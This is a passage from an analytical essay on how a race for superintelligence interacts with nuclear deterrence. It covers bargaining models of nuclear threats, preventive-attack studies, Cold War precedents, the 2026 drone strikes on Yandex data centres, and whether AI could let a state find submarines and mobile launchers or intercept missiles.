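With N at 990, a prize of 990 required a risk of 50%. If the leader values dominance at 9,900, the required risk is 9,900/10,890, or 91%. Few governments would value anything at ten times the harm of an all-out nuclear war. But the laggard might threaten only a single demonstration strike, because nobody would believe a bigger threat. If that strike would do the leader 110 units of harm, a prize of 990 is enough to raise the required risk to 90%.

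Uncertainty about AI helps the laggard. If the leader thinks its programme has only a 10% chance of producing dominance, a prize of 9,900 is worth 990 on average, and the required risk falls back to 50%. A leader that doubts the more dramatic forecasts is therefore easier to stop, although its rivals have less reason to stop it if they share those doubts.

The bigger change is that stopping is no longer free. An army that stays at home loses nothing, but a country that halts its AI programme while others continue may fall behind. If it expects to lose L by stopping, the required risk becomes

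(G + L)/(G + N)

which is Powell's formula for resolve with different letters. With G and N both at 990, an L of 500 raises the required risk from 50% to 75%. With L also at 990, it reaches 100%. A leader that fears falling behind as much as a nuclear strike has nothing to gain by giving in.

The laggard can reduce L by promising to stop too. If the leader believes the promise, L falls to zero and the required risk returns to 50%, even though the threat hasn't changed. Delaney expects a China worried enough to attack would also accept limits on its own AI. A nuclear threat from a state that kept racing would be much less effective, because it would look like an attempt to win.

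The laggard's resolve matters too. If it values the loss from living under a dominant rival at 900 and the loss from a nuclear war at 1,000, it will accept a risk of war of up to 90%. The belief that superintelligence decides everything therefore makes both governments more determined. In Powell's auction, the danger is greatest when each side thinks it would accept more risk than the other, and a race that both expect to settle their future comes close to that situation.

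The threat would also have to last, since a government can restart a training run at any time. Even a 1% chance of nuclear disaster each week compounds to about 41% over a year.

### Who would attack first

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask more broadly when the race might lead to a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks.

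Four variables shape the risk, as quoted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in his newsletter (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*): how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is rapid and the first country to reach AGI keeps its lead. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind then has time to catch up.

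Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. A preventive attack seemed more likely from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from a state trying to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this finding. The finding conflicts with MAIM, in which the laggard is the expected attacker. Nuclear threats from the laggard might give the leader another reason to attack first.

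The finding comes from reasoning about scenarios, since nobody has had a monopoly on AGI. It also depends on what leaders believe, which can change quickly. Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks less rewarding by building data centres that are dispersed, protected and able to stand in for one another. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make similar preparations, regardless of who wins the race. A laggard would lose far less by preparing to live with a rival's AI than by entering a nuclear confrontation.

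### China's bomb as a precedent

States have considered attacking a rival's most important weapons programme before. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States weighed action against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In July 1963 President Kennedy asked his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

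In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, studied the options for attacking China's nuclear sites. He doubted that the United States had found all the important ones, so even a successful raid might not prevent a test. He also judged that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify high military risks or great political damage. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test than attack without provocation. They still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action, but the Soviet ambassador seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted.

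In late August, American intelligence judged that China was unlikely to test a nuclear weapon before the end of the year, but China tested one on 16 October. Analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, which they had not realised it could produce in time. If the United States could misjudge a nuclear programme, with its reactors, enrichment plants and desert test site, a laggard could easily misjudge a rival's AI programme.

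The four variables fit this decision well. The expected shift in power was modest, and an attack would have had serious consequences and might not have worked. The United States held back even though China could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country that was behind in AI would be attacking a rival with thousands of nuclear weapons. The one factor that might make it more willing to attack is a belief that superintelligence would change the balance of power far more than China's first bomb did.

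The Soviet Union went further in 1969. Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island in March, and China then refused to negotiate for months. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist close to the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper that a strike on the Chinese test site was possible.

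China took the danger seriously. Its prime minister, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport on 11 September, senior leaders left the capital in October, and border talks began on 20 October. China probably agreed to them partly because of the threats. But it also carried out two nuclear tests in late September, one of them of a hydrogen bomb. It had little to lose by talking, while giving up its nuclear weapons would have left it defenceless against the next threat. The Soviet Union did not carry out the strike, although it was much stronger than China in both nuclear and conventional forces.

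### Drones over Yandex

Ukrainian drones carried out the first major attack on a Russian data centre in the night before 8 October 2026, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). They hit a machine-tool plant in Sasovo that housed a data centre of Yandex, one of the two companies behind Russia's large language models. The site, which held two Yandex supercomputers, stopped working completely, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Traffic on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of normal, although the company moved much of the work to other sites, according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026).

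Two more strikes within three days suggest that Ukraine wanted to hit Yandex, although the earlier strike may have been aimed at the plant. A drone attack on Kaluga disabled several modules of another data centre, and Yandex said it did not yet know when the equipment would work again (Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026). On 11 October a third site, in Vladimir, suspended operations, according to a Telegram channel cited in NV's *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline* (2026). Yandex has five data centres in Russia. Benson's *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026) describes major disruption to daily life.

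Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Any specific response is hard to identify because Russia was already bombarding Ukraine. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) reported that the first Ukrainian strike followed a series of Russian ones. Russia also did not respond with nuclear weapons in 2025, when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in Operation Spiderweb.

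A non-nuclear state thus used drones to put much of a nuclear power's largest internet company out of action. This supports the claim that data centres are vulnerable, and it suggests that a nuclear arsenal does not protect them from limited attacks. It is weaker evidence that a laggard would attack the United States. Ukraine was already at war and had only five sites to consider, all within reach of its drones. A peacetime attack on American data centres would start a war, and Russia or China would have to carry it out from much farther away.

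## Whether a weaker state's arsenal would survive a rival's AI

Nuclear compensation fails if the stronger side can destroy the weaker side's nuclear weapons or stop them in flight. A lead in AI might make this possible, because AI could help an attacker find a few hidden weapons in a mass of data and build sensors and interceptors cheaply enough to use in large numbers. A lead in tanks does not, because tanks cannot reach a submarine at sea or a missile in the air. Strategists call attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system counterforce. *The Standstill Conundrum* warned in 2021, before today's AI, that even mobile missiles and submarines might become vulnerable.

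Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that an attacker could try to destroy all the weaker state's weapons at once, cut the links between its leaders and their forces, or shoot down whatever the surviving forces launched. Missiles in fixed silos are the easiest to locate, though destroying one takes almost a direct hit. The weaker state's security therefore depends mainly on its mobile weapons.

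### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks and protect them by moving the trucks between hiding places. An attacker that knows only roughly where a launcher is would have to cover the whole area with nuclear explosions, and it has a limited number of warheads. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software trained on pictures of the launchers, which China parades through Beijing, could search this material much faster. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to hit by orders of magnitude.

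But software cannot find a launcher that no sensor has recorded. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and that both occur together over land only about 30% of the time. They checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found just 64 hours when cameras could have observed all four at once.

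Radar works at night and through cloud, but it costs more. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated tracking mobile launchers from space and found that it would take at least 50 radar satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, so the price may fall. But each covers about a hundredth as much ground as the large military radars that the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007, so an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of them.

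The side hiding its missiles has cheaper options, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys and moving launchers at night. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. In satellite images, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. A state can also keep its best countermeasures unused until a war, so an attacker could never be sure that software trained on peacetime data would still work. MacDonald concluded that, because of such countermeasures, radar satellites are unlikely to pose a serious threat to mobile missiles.

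All this applies only once the launchers have left their garrisons. In peacetime Russia and China keep most of them at known bases, where an attacker would not need AI to find them.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies find submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. At best, AI could locate a submarine by combining many faint clues, such as sonar recordings, small magnetic disturbances from a steel hull and traces of a wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

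Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes searching the oceans with large numbers of radar and laser satellites. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. But a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. Lasers are more promising. Pimpale writes that some can detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres, but they need clear weather. The drones that would then follow the submarine have limited endurance and cannot easily communicate in secret over long distances.

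Specialists in submarine warfare mostly doubt that AI will expose missile submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and that the improvement was gradual. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that climate change is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied, so the ocean may be getting harder to search. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, writes that a more sensitive detector gives more false alarms, and that no algorithm can remove this trade-off. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

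Stefanick also thinks that better sensors will help the submarines' owner more than the side hunting them. Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home, where they can lay mines, install listening devices and send out aircraft. American forces would have to bring their equipment into these waters and keep it working there during a war. The United States had 50 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

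Some forecasts are much bolder. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that an AI system could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5%, and a prediction that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, who point out that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and a great deal of data on the sounds its targets make.

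One precedent for a temporary advantage is the US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, the United States could not count on finding every submarine, and one that escaped could have carried enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

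### Disrupting command systems

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire instead of destroying the weapons. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, which makes this the hardest of the four threats to judge. Pimpale doubts that anyone could simply hack an early-warning system, but thinks an attacker might confuse or delay it. Even a few minutes' delay would give the attacker more time to hunt for launchers and submarines.

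Software cannot reach some parts of a command system. Certain bunkers lie 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Governments also keep several networks that use different frequencies and programs. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the weapons themselves are not connected to a network and rely on fairly old technology. An attacker would need to keep its access hidden for a long time and could not rehearse on the real system. If the victim discovered the access, it might take this as the start of a war.

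Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The letter may order a nuclear strike. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system that passes authority to lower levels if an attack cuts off the leadership.

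### Missile defence

A state that could intercept the few missiles left after its first strike would be more tempted to launch one. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) considered an attack on the United States by one North Korean missile or by ten, and concluded that American defences against such an attack are poor and will probably remain so for 15 years. One reason is that warheads and light decoys follow the same path through space. AI could help to tell them apart, but it would need reliable data on the decoys, which rivals can hide or falsify in their tests.

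Interceptors could instead hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any warheads or decoys. President Trump's Golden Dome programme includes satellites for this purpose. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) explain in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that it would need many satellites because they orbit the Earth, which leaves most of them too far from the launch site to help at any given moment.

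In their figures, the number of satellites a defender needs depends heavily on how long the missile burns. Russia's Topol missile burns for about 186 seconds. If the defender takes 45 seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, 141 seconds remain, enough for an interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres a second to reach a missile about 560 kilometres away. Against a missile that burns for only 100 seconds, which the physicist Richard Garwin thought possible in 1990, the reach falls to 220 kilometres. Each satellite then covers less than a sixth of the area, so the defender needs more than six times as many.

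Faster software could cut the 45 seconds to 15 and extend the reach against the quicker missile to 340 kilometres, still well short of 560. It would also leave people almost no time to decide, and the system might fire at a peaceful space launch. Stein and colleagues estimate that a defence would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, and that its owner would have to replace about a fifth of them every year.

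A weaker state can also bypass its rival's defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and a desperate government might try to smuggle a weapon into the enemy's country. But these are ways to retaliate after a catastrophe. Limited nuclear strikes are easier to block, as Russian planners feared in the 2000s, so a state that relies on a nuclear warning shot would lose that option first.

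### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale argues that these obstacles have lasted mainly because overcoming them costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the leader's costs might fall while its rival's stayed the same. If an interceptor cost $100,000, it would be cheaper than the missile it stops.

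Some of the evidence for this comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development makes up 28 to 48% of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 or 22%. Much of this money pays for office work that AI could do. Pimpale also mentions that the small cameras satellites use to tell which way they are pointing can cost over $100,000, although their parts cost a few thousand.

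Going by the same accounts, the saving might be smaller. If AI made research, sales and administration free, the companies would still have 31 to 51% of their costs, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects a tenfold reduction, which would also require large savings on parts and manufacturing. The interceptor example depends on a hundredfold reduction, since a tenfold one would only bring the price of interceptors down to that of missiles. Cheaper satellites would not help radar find a deep, slow submarine, because it leaves no wake for radar to detect.

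Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* sets its scenario in the mid-2030s. In it, a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare, and could then afford about 100,000 interceptors in space. The most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when only a few submarines are hidden. The necessary AI may arrive sooner, since leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. But factories, rocket launches and physical tests are harder to speed up, and Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually become the bottleneck.

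Winter-Levy and Lalwani, by contrast, expect second-strike forces to survive, which would limit what any lead in AI could achieve. The attacker has to solve every problem at once and cannot test the whole plan, while the defender often needs only simple countermeasures. AI can also help the defender hide, for example by controlling underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. As an example of deterrence, Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but cannot make it concede on matters it cares about.

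On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better technical case, at least while AI progress leaves rivals time to respond. They acknowledge that a very fast advance could change the answer. Even if they are right, power could still shift greatly. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country that lost the AI race could still protect its own territory with nuclear weapons, but the winner could defeat it in wars elsewhere, where the loser's nuclear threats would not be believable.

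### What 15 surviving warheads are worth

Suppose the weaker state has 300 warheads and its rival can destroy 95% of them in a first strike, leaving 15. If missile defences then stop 80% of those, three get through on average. The American Physical Society estimates that a single warhead over a large American city could kill a million people.

Destroying every warhead is much harder than it may seem from these percentages. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. For an even chance, it would need 99.8% against each one. In practice the chances are not independent, because warheads are grouped together. An attack that destroys 95% of the warheads on average would leave an average of 15, but a single undetected submarine might carry far more than that, so the attack could still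 fail disastrously.

Experts disagree about how much partial success matters. Many academics think even a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. The US government has long taken another view, called damage limitation, in which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy considers this a political question because no technical study can establish how much loss a leader would accept.

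A weaker state's arsenal can lose much of its value as compensation long before a rival could destroy it completely, even if nobody attacks. In the earlier calculation, an attacker that stood to gain 110, or lose 990 if nuclear weapons were used, was deterred by a risk of nuclear use above 10%. If counterforce and missile defence cut that loss to 110, the risk must exceed 50% to deter the attacker. The arsenal might still protect the weaker state from conquest but would do less to protect a distant ally or a disputed province.

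### Acting before the arsenal loses value

The danger is greatest if the leader's AI improves faster than its rival can adapt. The rival could see thousands of interceptors go into orbit, but it might never learn that new software had made its launchers easier to find in old satellite data, so it would have to act on suspicion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* therefore considers how beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the nuclear risks that countries will take.

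A government that expects that only 15 of its 300 warheads would survive an attack in five years has more power to threaten now than later. It could demand limits on interceptors, surveillance satellites or AI itself. But this would be compellence, with its difficulties, and Pimpale notes that the leading state has little reason to sign a treaty that helps only the side that is behind.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) applies the same logic to the race for superintelligence, which could give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents. If those countries expect this, they have reason to attack the project before it is finished, while their deterrents still work. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the prospect of a decisive advantage, the usual argument for racing, is also an argument against it, and that rivals would do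 better to agree on restraint if each could verify the other's compliance. They assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrents. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, rivals have less reason both to race and to attack.

The weaker state could also disperse its weapons by sending launchers onto the roads and more submarines to sea, where they are harder to destroy. But Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival that can see the preparations may be tempted to strike before they are complete. Keeping the weapons dispersed all the time avoids this danger but costs more and makes accidents more likely.

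Finally, the government could loosen its control over the weapons. Pimpale estimates that missiles from a nearby submarine could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders might need 15 or more to assess an attack and order a reply. That gap is a reason to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed. Goldstein and Salib expect that frightened governments might also let more officers order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. NATO delegated launch authority in the 1950s for similar reasons, and ran the same risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

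AI could add to that risk if governments use it to interpret warnings. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's confident analysis over their own judgment. This part of the pessimists' case does not depend on a disarming strike working, because fear of one is enough to change how governments handle their weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani share the concern, although they expect deterrence to survive.

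### Large and small arsenals

Russia has the best chance of keeping a usable deterrent without advanced AI. If an attack destroyed 95% of its roughly 2,600 strategic warheads, about 130 would remain. It also has submarines in protected waters and can build decoys without matching American software. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that these advantages are temporary, because a country without its own AI industry will fall further behind until its economy and armed forces become obsolete. That is possible over decades, but North Korea has shown that a nuclear-armed state can survive for a long time with a tiny economy.

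China has far fewer warheads, and the same attack would leave about 31 of its 620. But it has a strong AI industry and could develop countermeasures quickly, so the essay describes it as a harder target than Russia in the long run.

Pakistan would have eight or nine of its roughly 170 warheads left. An American lead in AI would matter to Pakistan mostly if the United States shared the results with India. Pakistan stores its warheads in parts, which would then be a weakness because an enemy that found the sites could attack before Pakistan assembled the weapons. The Arms Control Association cites India's 2025 strikes as an example of an attack on nuclear-related sites that could provoke nuclear retaliation, although India denied targeting the Kirana Hills.

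North Korea is even more exposed because a small arsenal is easier to destroy completely. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon would have about a 60% chance of destroying an entire arsenal of 50, compared with about 5% for an arsenal of 300. North Korea also has so few long-range missiles that an American defence might one day stop them, though by the forum essay's estimate, stopping even one modern North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 space interceptors. Its shorter-range missiles would still threaten South Korea and Japan.

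A government with few nuclear weapons cannot count on many surviving an attack, so it has a stronger reason to fire them early. In 2022 North Korea announced that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".
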